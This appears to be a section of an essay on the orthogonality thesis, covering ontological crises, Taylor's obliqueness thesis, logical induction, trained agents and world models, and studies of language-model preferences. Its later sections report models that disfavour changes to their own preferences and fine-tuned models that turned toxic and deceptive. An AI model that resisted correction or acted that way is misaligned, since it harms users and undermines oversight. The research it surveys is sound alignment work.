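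A commenter on the first article thinks the problem comes from an unrealistic example, because no sensible designer would define diamond in terms of the machine's first theory of physics. A machine that had learned from experience what diamonds are could use the same method under a new theory, or its idea of diamond would change along with its physics. This is a good reason to expect fewer disasters like the one with the imaginary computer. It doesn't settle cases such as carbon-14 if the machine's experience never included them, and the commenter accepts that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem.

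### Translating a goal into a new ontology

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, uses the term "ontological crisis" for the situation of an agent whose goal has no clear meaning in its new ontology. One way to avoid such a crisis is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensory input, which stays the same kind of thing whatever the agent learns. AIXI does this, which is why a false report of success would satisfy it, and de Blanc rejects the approach for that reason.

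He proposes leaving the goal in the old ontology and building a map from the new one back to it. Each state in the new model then gets the value of the old states it corresponds to:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(t)$$

Here $s$ is a state in the new model, $t$ is a state in the old one, and $\phi(t \mid s)$ is the probability that $s$ corresponds to $t$.

To find the map, de Blanc works with simple models that have a fixed number of hidden states. Each model gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and the probability of each sensation in each state. He looks for two maps, one from new to old and one from old to new, that let each model simulate the other. For instance, one can translate a state of the new model into the old one, predict there what an action will do, and translate the answer back. The result should be close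 to what the new model predicts directly, and the two models should also predict similar sensations. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A computer program searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the search, and the value of each place under two goals. The second goal, to stand in the second place from the left, is not in de Blanc's example.

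| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | second | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | second (0.503) or third (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | third | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | fourth | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent walks to the right end, as most people would expect. With the other goal, it treats the middle of the corridor as about half a success. That may be reasonable, but the old goal doesn't imply it, and another method might give the middle no value. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it requires too much computation for large models. His program also stopped at different solutions depending on where it started, so even this small corridor had more than one candidate translation.

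Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who once worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds this and the other known repairs unsatisfactory. She says the easy case is a new theory that agrees with the old one and only adds detail, because a map between the two can then preserve all the old structure. But physics has often changed in other ways. She compares the change from Newton's mechanics to relativity with finding that a house has more rooms than you thought, connected differently. You have to stretch your old plan somewhere to line it up with the real house.

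De Blanc's approach is roughly to choose the translation that distorts the plan least. That requires a way to measure distortion, and Taylor sees no reason why rationality should favour one measure over another. Choosing a measure seems to her more like having a preference. If she is right, the translated goal depends partly on a choice that neither the old goal nor the new facts can settle. One critic replied that a few failed attempts are very weak evidence that no good general method exists. Taylor has said she would change her mind if someone found one.

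### Caring about what things turn out to be

The most developed opposing view is in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, which argues that learning what something consists of should not, by default, change how much we value it. People who valued warmth for its own sake might despair on learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles, thinking that the universe contains no real warmth. Or they might conclude that warmth had been moving particles all along, and still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter. *Rescuing the utility function* recommends the second response. Similarly, someone who learns that a sock is made of woven threads still owns socks.

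Human experience suggests that goals can survive a change of concepts, but don't always. Physics students learn quantum mechanics without losing their taste in music, although it changes their picture of what exists about as much as any theory could. Someone who stops believing in God, however, may give up many goals. The students probably keep their goals partly because they keep their everyday concepts and use quantum theory only when they need it. A paperclip maximiser might do the same. Arbital's article on ontology identification predicts that a realistic diamond maker would think about wings when designing aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, but adds that nobody has worked out how to do probability theory with such multi-level models.

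The rescue is advice about what we should value, not a prediction that every intelligent agent will follow it. According to Arbital, a person who lost all interest in warmth would be just as consistent as one who transferred that interest to moving particles. A harder case arises if people had always counted the heat of chilli peppers as a kind of warmth. Once they learned that the two have little in common, they would have to decide whether to keep valuing both. The article therefore offers a sensible default, but it also supports Taylor's claim that an old goal and a new theory don't always determine a new goal.

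### The obliqueness thesis

In 2024 Taylor proposed the obliqueness thesis, that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without making all agents want the same thing. She rejects strong orthogonality. She also rejects diagonality, her term for the view, which she derives from the philosopher Nick Land, that all agents approach the same goals as they become more intelligent.

The thesis is also about how minds work. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out a standard model of a rational agent, with one function for how likely the agent thinks things are and another for how much it values them. If real minds were like this, learning could change the first function without changing the agent's basic values. Taylor doubts that advanced agents, or people, separate so neatly into beliefs and values. She expects them to have parts that change as they think but don't end up the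 same in every agent.

One of her arguments for this is based on ontological crises. More intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies, and agents express their goals in terms of their ontologies, so intelligence and goals should be correlated. She suggests that wanting paperclips is natural at about the human level of intelligence and less natural above it.

She makes a related point about program length. If strong orthogonality were true, she says, an agent's program should be about as long as the program for its intelligence plus the description of its goal. But some goals use concepts the agent already needs for thinking, so they add less code. Suppose we weight agents as Legg and Hutter weight environments, halving the weight for each extra bit. A goal that saves ten bits then makes its agent 1,024 times as likely. This is a strong reason not to treat intelligence and goals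 as statistically independent. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's wording, because he claims only that a goal brings no *extra* difficulty, and a goal that saves some effort doesn't contradict that.

An earlier essay, *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016), made the bolder claim that some utility functions don't correspond to anything in the physics of our universe, and that a mind with one of them would not process information in a meaningful way. An example might be a machine whose goal is to maximise phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. The machine would fail, but so would anyone we paid to do the same job, and Yudkowsky's thesis already makes an exception for goals that nobody can achieve. It also isn't obvious that the machine would think badly, since it might become an excellent chemist while looking for phlogiston.

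Taylor considers her argument from bounded rationality stronger than some of her others. In a complicated world, perfect rationality takes more computation than any real agent can do, so she thinks arguments about ideal agents such as AIXI avoid the question by assuming extremely high intelligence from the start. Real agents use shortcuts, and the less intelligent ones tend to have confused and inconsistent preferences. A more intelligent agent is more likely to notice and remove circular preferences, which would let someone take its money. This makes it hard to combine high intelligence with muddled preferences, or low intelligence with perfectly consistent ones.

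This does show that intelligence correlates with preferences, but mainly with how well they fit together. A machine can be perfectly consistent whether it wants paperclips or staples. Taylor accepts this and uses it to argue against diagonality. She argues that rules of consistency may be only some of the constraints on an intelligent agent's goals. She adds that an animal needs a fairly complex brain to have social values, and that an animal that can't do mathematics won't care about mathematical beauty. A defender of strong orthogonality could accept both examples, because the difficulty of a goal includes the difficulty of understanding it.

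Taylor also points to people who change their values after thinking about them. Someone may believe that he would stop being himself if his atoms were replaced, then decide that only their arrangement matters. She thinks people who have thought longest about such questions accept this kind of conclusion more often. She finds it hard to describe the change as learning a new fact while wanting the same things. But her evidence is informal, and people who enjoy these questions may have been different to begin with.

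She doesn't claim to know how large the effect is. She roughly guesses that values lie three degrees from complete convergence, though she admits it isn't clear what question she is answering. One commenter preferred an estimate of 60 degrees.

### Logical induction

Taylor's most technical argument is about a kind of uncertainty that ordinary probability theory leaves out. In that theory, an agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, including whether the trillionth digit of pi is a 7. A real reasoner has to calculate the digit to find out, and before doing so might reasonably give a 7 a probability of 10%.

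*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a way to assign such probabilities and improve them over time. It treats them as prices in a market, where a share in a mathematical statement costs the statement's current probability and pays 1 if the statement is true. A theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proven statements, while computer programs act as traders and try to profit from mistakes in the prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible profits can grow without limit while its possible losses can't. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that "efficiently" means in polynomial time, so the trader's running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of its task.

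For example, suppose that two statements each have a price of 0.6, and the theorem prover shows that they can't both be true. A trader who sells one share in each receives 1.2 and will have to pay out at most 1, so it makes at least 0.2. If the prices stayed the same, it could repeat the trade forever, so a market that no trader can exploit must correct them. *Logical Induction* proves that for any such theorem prover, a computer program can produce a sequence of prices that meets this standard. The known method takes far too much computation for practical use, but it shows how an inconsistent reasoner could gradually become consistent.

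The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can list, has some statements that it can neither prove nor refute. Even with unlimited time, logical inductors can settle on different probabilities for these statements. Taylor takes this as evidence against diagonality, because not even beliefs all converge.

But the reasoner can't fix these probabilities at the start, because it usually doesn't know which statements will turn out to be undecidable, and it has to make the probabilities consistent with one another. Even if both statements given a probability of 0.6 were undecidable, their probabilities would have to fall until they added up to no more than 1. Thinking forces some change but doesn't fully determine the result, which might be 0.5 each, or 0.6 and 0.4.

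Taylor extends this to goals by imagining that the formal language has extra symbols for how good each outcome is. The reasoner then assigns a probability to a statement such as "outcome A is better than outcome B", and revises it along with its other probabilities. Its values would change as it thought, but not necessarily towards those of other reasoners.

The answer depends largely on whether the agent has to guess at its goal. A designer could instead write a fixed procedure for counting paperclips and use the logical inductor only to predict the count. More thought would then improve the predictions without changing the procedure. Taylor replies that even if the goal could be isolated this way, the beliefs would still contain free choices. Two machines with the same counting procedure might disagree permanently about some undecidable statement and act differently because of it, so the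 designer would have to worry about the machine's beliefs as well as its goal. A critic answers that if an undecidable statement affects how best to achieve a goal, that is part of the difficulty of the goal, and strong orthogonality already allows for such difficulty.

Taylor also doubts that a machine with separate beliefs and goals would stay that way. A powerful search through many programs may turn up one that pursues its own goals and takes over the larger system. For example, a trader inside a logical inductor might distort prices to influence the outside world. A commenter was confident that designers could build defences against this. Neither had a test that would settle the disagreement.

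### Trading beliefs against values

Taylor also argues that an agent's behaviour alone doesn't let us tell its beliefs apart from its values. In the extreme case of the diamond maker, Arbital points out that a machine certain that the universe contains no quarks behaves exactly like one that considers quarks possible but doesn't care what happens in a universe that has them.

A more ordinary case is two people deciding whether to take an umbrella. The first thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. The second thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather but cares half as much as the first about what happens if it rains.

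| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First person: probability** | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Umbrella | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| **Second person: probability** | 2/3 | 1/3 | |
| Umbrella | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |

Both people take the umbrella. The second person's expected utilities are two thirds of the first person's, and shrinking every number by the same factor can't change which is largest.

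The same thing works for any number of options and states of the world. Let $P(w)$ be the probability of state $w$, and let $U(a,w)$ be the utility of action $a$ in that state. Choose any positive number $c(w)$ for each state, then define new probabilities and utilities:

$$P'(w) = \frac{c(w)\,P(w)}{Z}, \qquad U'(a,w) = \frac{U(a,w)}{c(w)}, \qquad Z = \sum_w c(w)\,P(w)$$

The number $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When we calculate the new expected utility, $c(w)$ cancels:

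$$\sum_w P'(w)\,U'(a,w) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w)$$

$Z$ is the same for every action, so the ranking of actions does not change. In the umbrella example, $c$ is 2 for rain and 1 for dry weather, so $Z$ is 1.5.

The two people can keep agreeing as they learn. Suppose they both see dark clouds, which are three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. The first person's probability of rain rises to 3/4 and the second person's to 6/7. Taking the umbrella is now worth 5 to the first person and going without it is worth 1.25. For the second person, the values are about 2.86 and 0.71. Both people therefore value taking the umbrella four times as much as going without it.

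The construction assumes that both people maximise expected utility and that taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Its multipliers must be positive, so it can't make an impossible state possible. It also lets the value of a thing depend on the state of the world. If we knew that a ten-pound note was worth the same to someone in rain and in dry weather, we could discover her probabilities by offering her bets, but the second person must value the note half as much when it rains. The statistician Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice rules out this kind of trade between probability and value by assuming that an outcome's value doesn't depend on the state. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about which world it is in, permits even stranger trades.

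A rule about which beliefs are correct would also distinguish the two people. The model in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* includes one, the Probability Coordination Principle, which roughly requires agents to match their beliefs to known objective chances. If the chance of rain is known to be one half, the second person is wrong to put it at two thirds. If she corrects this without changing her values, both options are worth 2.5 to her, so she no longer has a reason to prefer the umbrella.

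Taylor concludes that since nobody thinks strong orthogonality holds for beliefs, it probably doesn't hold for values either. She notes that Yudkowsky's own argument relies on the same kind of exchange, because he asks us to imagine aliens who pay for paperclips rather than wanting paperclips for their own sake. She rightly considers this argument weaker than the one from bounded rationality. It proves that choices alone don't reveal a unique pair of beliefs and values, but the agent may still have a definite pair, just as a rectangle has sides of definite lengths even though we can't work them out from its area. If a program has an explicit utility function, as in one of Armstrong's cases, an engineer can read it. The argument is more troubling for brains and other systems in which nobody has found a separate place for values.

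### Goals that do not fit in a world model

In May 2026 another critic argued that an agent can want only what its world model can express. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, avoids places that are very hot or very cold, but it has no concept of a job and so can't want one. The critic takes this to refute the orthogonality thesis, and adds that greater intelligence would not remove the limit altogether. Any agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so its model must leave things out, and some concepts will always be too large for it.

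The worm is a poor counterexample to weak orthogonality, which is a claim about arbitrarily intelligent agents, and Bostrom had already made an exception for simple systems. A commenter made a similar point about the strong form, which allows for the difficulty of the goal and can include the difficulty of the concepts the goal needs. The argument about size does apply to superintelligent machines, but it rules out only enormous goals, and making paperclips isn't one of them. An agent can also want something without having a full model of it, just as a collector can want every book in a library without knowing what most of them say.

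The critic makes a useful distinction between revealed and internal goals. A revealed goal is one an observer attributes to something because of what it reliably brings about. In this sense, a growing ice crystal has the goal of making more ice, and an animal has the goal of spreading its genes. An internal goal is one the agent represents in its own world model, such as finding food. An observer can describe a revealed goal in terms the agent would never understand, so the limits of the agent's model don't restrict which revealed goals it can have. The critic therefore thinks orthogonality is much easier to defend for revealed goals. Armstrong's informal test, which looks for similar outcomes from different starting positions, identifies revealed goals.

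In animals the two kinds of goal are connected, because internal goals such as finding food evolved because they helped the animals' ancestors breed. The critic suggests that world models evolved for the same reason, so an animal's concepts are largely those it needs to want useful things and get them. If so, selection shapes intelligence and goals together, and we should not expect every combination of the two among the agents it produces. This adds to the doubts about empirical orthogonality that *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* raised, although the critic does not estimate how strong the connection is.

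## Trained systems: what it costs to be ready for any goal

Engineers can build an agent's knowledge and goal as separate parts, or let one training process shape both. Armstrong's easiest case for the orthogonality thesis was a program with separate parts, because a designer can replace its utility function without changing the part that plans. In the blog post *Orthogonality is expensive*, a writer who goes by Beren argues that complete separation is too inefficient to expect in capable machines, and that neither people nor powerful neural networks have it.

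Beren distinguishes orthogonality in design from orthogonality at run time. The first means that somebody could build an agent for any goal. The second means that a single agent could switch between arbitrary goals while operating, which doesn't follow from the first. Bostrom and Yudkowsky make claims about design, while Beren's argument is about run time.

### A planner and a trained habit

The easiest agent to redirect has a world model, a reward function that scores the predicted results, and a planner that searches for the actions with the best score. If such an agent drives a delivery van and we change its reward from parcels delivered to fuel saved, it chooses different routes but keeps its predictions, as AIXI would. The drawback is that searching through the consequences of many possible actions at every step takes a lot of computation.

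Much of that computation is unnecessary if the goal never changes. In model-free reinforcement learning, engineers use rewards to train a network to map a situation directly to an action, or to an estimate of how good each action is. The system does most of its planning in advance, during training, and then acts quickly. But the reward used in training shapes all its learned behavior. A van trained only to deliver parcels quickly might drive very badly if we suddenly wanted it to save fuel, and we couldn't fix this by replacing a single component.

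End-to-end training on one reward also limits what a system learns. Beren's example is the original deep Q-learning work, in which a network learned to play video games from the screen and the score. Such a network learns what helps it earn that reward and ignores the rest. If the van's reward never depended on fuel, training would not push it to learn how much fuel each hill uses. We could not recover that information from the network later, so the van would have to go back and gather it.

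Most real systems fall between these extremes. Beren thinks where a system falls depends on how many tasks it must perform and which resources are scarcest. He also thinks this trade-off will help determine whether the future contains a few general systems or many small, specialised ones.

### Ten features and forty-five goals

To see what readiness requires, suppose a stone can have or lack each of ten features, such as being heavy, shiny or magnetic, which gives 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, kinds of stone. An agent examines each stone once, stores a record of it, and later uses the record to decide whether to collect the stone. The agent's goal depends on only two of the features.

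If the agent knows from the start that its goal concerns weight and shine, its records need to distinguish only four states: heavy and shiny, heavy and dull, light and shiny, and light and dull. If the goal could concern any of the 45 possible pairs of features, the records must distinguish all 1,024 states, because any two kinds of stone differ in at least one feature, and for some goal that feature determines whether the agent should collect the stone.

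| What the agent must be ready for | Features to record | States to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| One known pair | 2 | 4 |
| Any of the 6 pairs among four features | 4 | 16 |
| Five pairs that share no feature | 10 | 1,024 |
| Any of the 45 pairs | 10 | 1,024 |

In the third row, five sufficiently different goals are as demanding as all 45, so an agent doesn't need many goals before it has to know everything.

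How much more memory the agent needs to be ready for any goal depends on what it stores. Recording ten features of a stone takes ten bits instead of two, or five times as much memory. But a table with a separate entry for every kind of stone needs 1,024 entries instead of four, or 256 times as many. An agent that learned its goal before examining a stone could check just the two relevant features, using a four-line table for each of the 45 goals, or 180 lines in all. It needs the full 1,024 states only when it has to record or learn things before it knows what they are for. Even then, the table can be shorter if some features are related. For example, if every magnetic stone is heavy, some of the 1,024 kinds never occur.

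The example also leaves out how likely each goal is. If the other 44 goals never come up, the eight extra bits are useless to the agent. The next section quantifies this.

### Does the cost refute the orthogonality thesis?

Several readers replied that Beren's argument doesn't refute the original thesis, which is only about which agents are possible. A reader of *orthogonality is expensive*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the thesis requires only that each goal have some possible agent that pursues it, not that one agent be able to pursue every goal. Agents with different goals need not have any parts in common.

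The stones support this reply. A specialist needs only four states, whichever pair of features its goal depends on, so no goal is harder than any other, as strong orthogonality would predict. The 1,024 states are needed because the goal isn't known in advance.

Another reader of the summary answered that this version of the thesis is trivially true and that people use it to support a bolder claim. In the usual story, a simple AI with a silly goal becomes far more intelligent and keeps the goal. But if goals and abilities are closely correlated in trained systems, an AI might have to give up part of its goal to improve, or only AIs with certain goals might be able to improve. If progress was slow and people deleted honest but badly behaved systems, selection might even favour friendly ones. The first reader replied that an AI could be dangerous even if its goal changed. If very few goals are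 compatible with human life, a slight change in a useful goal could be enough. The two readers were disagreeing about empirical orthogonality, and neither had evidence about how much goals change or in which direction.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose considers even the strong form obviously false. She argues that knowledge and skills suit some goals better than others, and that some goals are much harder to instil because training data for them is harder to find. For instance, people have recorded many helpful conversations but no successful thousand-year plans. This refutes strong orthogonality only if a shortage of data counts as part of a goal's own difficulty. It is a better argument against empirical orthogonality, since developers will tend to produce agents with the goals and skills for which they have examples.

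Another commenter rejected Beren's use of the word "orthogonality" but accepted most of his argument. If two vastly superhuman agents have the same computing power, but one makes paperclips and the other looks for prime numbers, the first will almost certainly know more about metallurgy and the second more about primes, even though this knowledge is part of their world models rather than their goals. Two agents can therefore be equally good at achieving their own goals without knowing the same things. If we gave both a metallurgy exam, we might wrongly conclude that the one looking for primes was less intelligent.

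### When an agent has to model the world

A specialist can ignore much of the world because it has one goal in one setting. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two results about agents that can't. An older result, the good regulator theorem of 1970, is much weaker than its reputation suggests. People used to cite it as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system, but even a controller that does the same thing in every state can satisfy the theorem.

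Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent whose goal stays the same while its environment changes. They describe the environment as a network of causes. In a hospital, for example, the season might affect the number of infections, and infections might cause fever. The agent observes some of these variables and makes one decision. The environment can change through a *local intervention*, which changes a variable without regard to the others, perhaps by fixing or reversing its value, or through a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which change has occurred and must decide well without practising. Richens and Everitt compare it with a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that affects their illnesses.

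They prove that if the agent decides optimally after every such change, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causes of its utility, including how these affect one another and with what probabilities. The proof uses the points at which the best decision changes. Suppose the agent has to say whether a patient is infected and scores a point for being right. It should say "infected" when the probability is above one half. Now suppose an outbreak infects a random share of the patients, and the agent switches from "not infected" to "infected" when that share reaches 37.5%. At that point the total probability of infection must be one half. The outbreak accounts for 0.375, so ordinary infections among the remaining 62.5% of patients must account for the other 0.125. We can therefore deduce from the switch in the agent's answer that the ordinary infection rate is 20%.

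Real agents rarely decide optimally, but we can still recover an approximate causal model if the agent's expected utility falls only slightly short of the maximum. The model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and some weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with a good causal model has the information to decide well after these changes for any utility that depends on the modelled variables.

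The proof requires that the agent's decision not affect the variables that determine its utility. This is true of diagnosis but not of driving, though Richens and Everitt expect to be able to remove the restriction. The best decision must also depend on the state of the environment. Some finely balanced environments are exceptions, such as one in which a variable changes the spread of outcomes but not their average. The most demanding condition is that the agent cope with interventions on every variable. An agent that copes with fewer may have a less complete model.

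This result qualifies Beren's argument. A system with one goal may still learn enough to serve other goals if it has to succeed in many different circumstances. But the result guarantees only that the system learns the causes of its utility. A diagnostic system doesn't need to know the colour of the ward's walls if the colour neither affects infections nor helps to detect them.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reverse the situation by keeping the environment fixed and changing the goal. Their agent receives its goal as an input, so it is exactly the kind of agent that can switch goals at run time. They assume that:

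- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in;
- the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other;
- the probabilities governing what happens next don't change over time.

A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* $n$ is the maximum number of steps in a sequence. The *failure rate* $\delta$ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 90% of the best possible chance.

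Let $P$ be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state, and let $\hat P$ be the estimate we can extract from the agent's behaviour. For any depth greater than 1, the theorem is:

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the true probability is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error in the agent's encoded probability is at most about 0.24 for a depth of 11, 0.07 for a depth of 101 and 0.02 for a depth of 1,001. Even an agent that often fails needs accurate information to handle long sequences. With a failure rate of 0.9, an agent that can handle goals of depth 1,001 must still encode this probability to within 0.07.

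The proof recovers the information from the agent's choices between incompatible goals. For example, suppose that pressing a switch sometimes lights a lamp. We ask the agent to press it 100 times and get light either at most 30 times or more than 30 times, with its first action committing it to one of the two. A competent agent will usually choose the more likely option. We can estimate how often the lamp lights by varying the threshold and seeing where the agent's choice changes. The proof needs only a small set of such simple goals, much as five pairs of features were enough to make every fact about the stones relevant.

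The formula also allows such an agent to be unaware of some rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the permitted error is about 0.015 when the depth is 101 and the failure rate is 0.1. That error is larger than the probability, so the theorem doesn't require the agent to know that the event can happen. Agents that pursue only immediate results may need to know even less. Richens and colleagues prove that when every goal must be achieved on the next step, even an optimal agent's behaviour need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

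They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on near-perfect agents, at least in small environments.

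A policy can encode a world model without using it to plan. The information might be spread across many separate habits, and we might have to test the agent on many goals to reconstruct the model. Richens and colleagues make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense. Their proof also does not cover agents that see only part of their surroundings, which include every animal and most robots.

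The two results require different kinds of knowledge. Suppose a room's heater and a warning light always come on together. An agent trying to bring about some combination of heater and light states can succeed by knowing which of its actions usually leads there, without knowing whether the heater controls the light or the reverse. But if somebody disconnects the light, the agent must know which controls the other to predict whether the heater will still work. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

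They also suggest an explanation for the evolution of intelligence. An animal that would die if it failed to navigate successfully at the first attempt would need a world model, which might then support imagination, causal reasoning and social understanding. This explanation doesn't depend on a complicated social life or an uncertain food supply. It plausibly describes what a successful navigator must know, but the theorem doesn't establish that real animals faced enough long and varied tasks, or that the benefit outweighed the drawbacks of the brain it required. Researchers have used simulated creatures to study similar questions about perception, including whether having varied goals makes accurate perception worthwhile.

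### What language models prefer

Neither theorem restricts an agent's final goals, since both take the goal as given. Language models provide some evidence about goals. Engineers train them first to predict text of every kind and then usually to behave as assistants. A commenter on Beren's post suggested that these models have a limited form of run-time orthogonality, because they can pursue almost any goal that is plausible given their training text, including most goals a person might have. But they contain no explicit utility function, so researchers have to infer their preferences.

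Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. Each pair appeared in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first. The researchers then tried to place all the outcomes on a single scale for each model, using the formula:

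$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu_x$ is the average utility of outcome $x$, $\sigma_x^2$ measures how much that utility varies from one choice to the next, and $\Phi$ is the standard bell-curve function that turns the gap between the two averages into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time. If the average for $x$ is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses $x$ about 84% of the time. The formula fits well only if the model's choices roughly follow one ranking.

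The estimated utilities fitted the preferences of larger models better. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, and the largest models had cycles in under 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models were less favourable to futures in which their own preferences had reversed. This resembles Bostrom's prediction that agents will want to keep their goals, although Mazeika and colleagues say it does not show that the models actively resist change.

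More capable models had more similar preferences, so ability and preferences were not independent in this group. This is the result that bears most directly on orthogonality. But Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from overlapping training data. If so, it reflects how companies make language models rather than an effect of intelligence itself. To separate these explanations, we would need equally capable models trained on very different material. In another experiment, the researchers retrained a model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its political bias decreased, including in situations outside the training examples. This suggests that developers can change a model's preferences without building a new model, even though it has no reward function they can replace.

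Later work confirms that a single ranking can fit a model's choices but casts doubt on whether the model therefore has values. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four subjects: religions, animals, countries and policies. The rankings predicted choices not used to fit them with an average accuracy of 94.4%. The study then used these rankings in behavioural experiments and concluded that stated preferences may fail to act as incentives. If so, they are poor evidence of final goals, which ought to affect what an agent does.

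In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) devised a stricter test. They took 100 of the original statements and wrote six variations of each, three with less of whatever made the outcome desirable and three with more. Versions of a statement about a new medicine, for instance, might range from slight relief to a complete cure. They compared all seven versions with 30 other statements. A model that chooses the medicine over something else should be at least as likely to choose a better medicine over the same alternative.

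| Model | Consistent sequences without reasoning | Consistent sequences with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model was the most consistent, and letting a model reason before answering mattered more than making it larger. This challenges the claim that coherent values emerge with scale. But the test is strict, because one small dip, such as from 50% to 48%, makes a sequence of seven count as inconsistent. Another AI model also helped determine which sequences were in the right order, so a tested model with a different ranking could fail even if its answers were consistent with that ranking.

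A model's preferences may also depend on the context in which people use it. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models ranked countries differently depending on the context of use, and fit a separate set of utilities for each context. Mazeika and colleagues had treated such rankings as stable properties of a model, reporting, for example, that GPT-4o would exchange roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If rankings change with context, a model may not have a single set of goals. The context would then act partly as a replaceable goal, and language models would be closer to run-time orthogonality than their end-to-end training suggests.

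### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often *fine-tune* a finished model by training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. If a model's goals and skills were fully separate, developers could teach it a new skill without affecting the goals it appeared to have. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also began giving toxic and otherwise harmful answers to unrelated questions. The effect was greatest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model.

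Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as educational, so the flawed code alone can't explain the change. It seems to depend on the apparent purpose of writing the code, since giving someone dangerous code without a warning, unlike providing it for a lesson, is a kind of betrayal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) offers a similar interpretation. When it repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, misalignment increased on all six tests. The largest increase was 23.1 percentage points, in deception, compared with 13.4 points on a set of general alignment questions.

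The effect also occurs in newer models, though not in all of them. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared training on insecure code with training on secure code in two GPT and two Qwen models. The larger Qwen model has 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Alignment fell in all four models after training on insecure code. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites earlier work that found no effect in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Overtrained* itself counted an effect as consistent only if it appeared in two separate training runs.

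Developers would like to know whether they can teach the narrow skill without the broader change. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* attributes the problem to too much training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried various training schedules but found none that clearly preserved broad alignment while teaching the narrow task equally well. These findings are compatible, because stopping early may protect a model partly by limiting how much of the task it learns. Zhang and colleagues also compared the networks' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning, and found a moderate to high overlap between the changes for training prompts and those for test questions. We would expect this overlap if the same parts of the network affect both the narrow task and general conduct. However, they tested only some schedules, and another method might teach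 the skill without the broader change.

It is less clear that these models acquired a new final goal. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the change as an erosion of earlier safety training, so the models may have lost restraints rather than gained a goal of causing harm. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more. This fits the erosion explanation, but those models also had more alignment to lose. Either way, the experiments count against a clean separation of ability and goals in trained systems, but not against Bostrom's thesis. A model that remained good at programming while its conduct became worse would be a small example of ability without good values.

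## Desert seeds and a weather cue: what a piece of knowledge is worth

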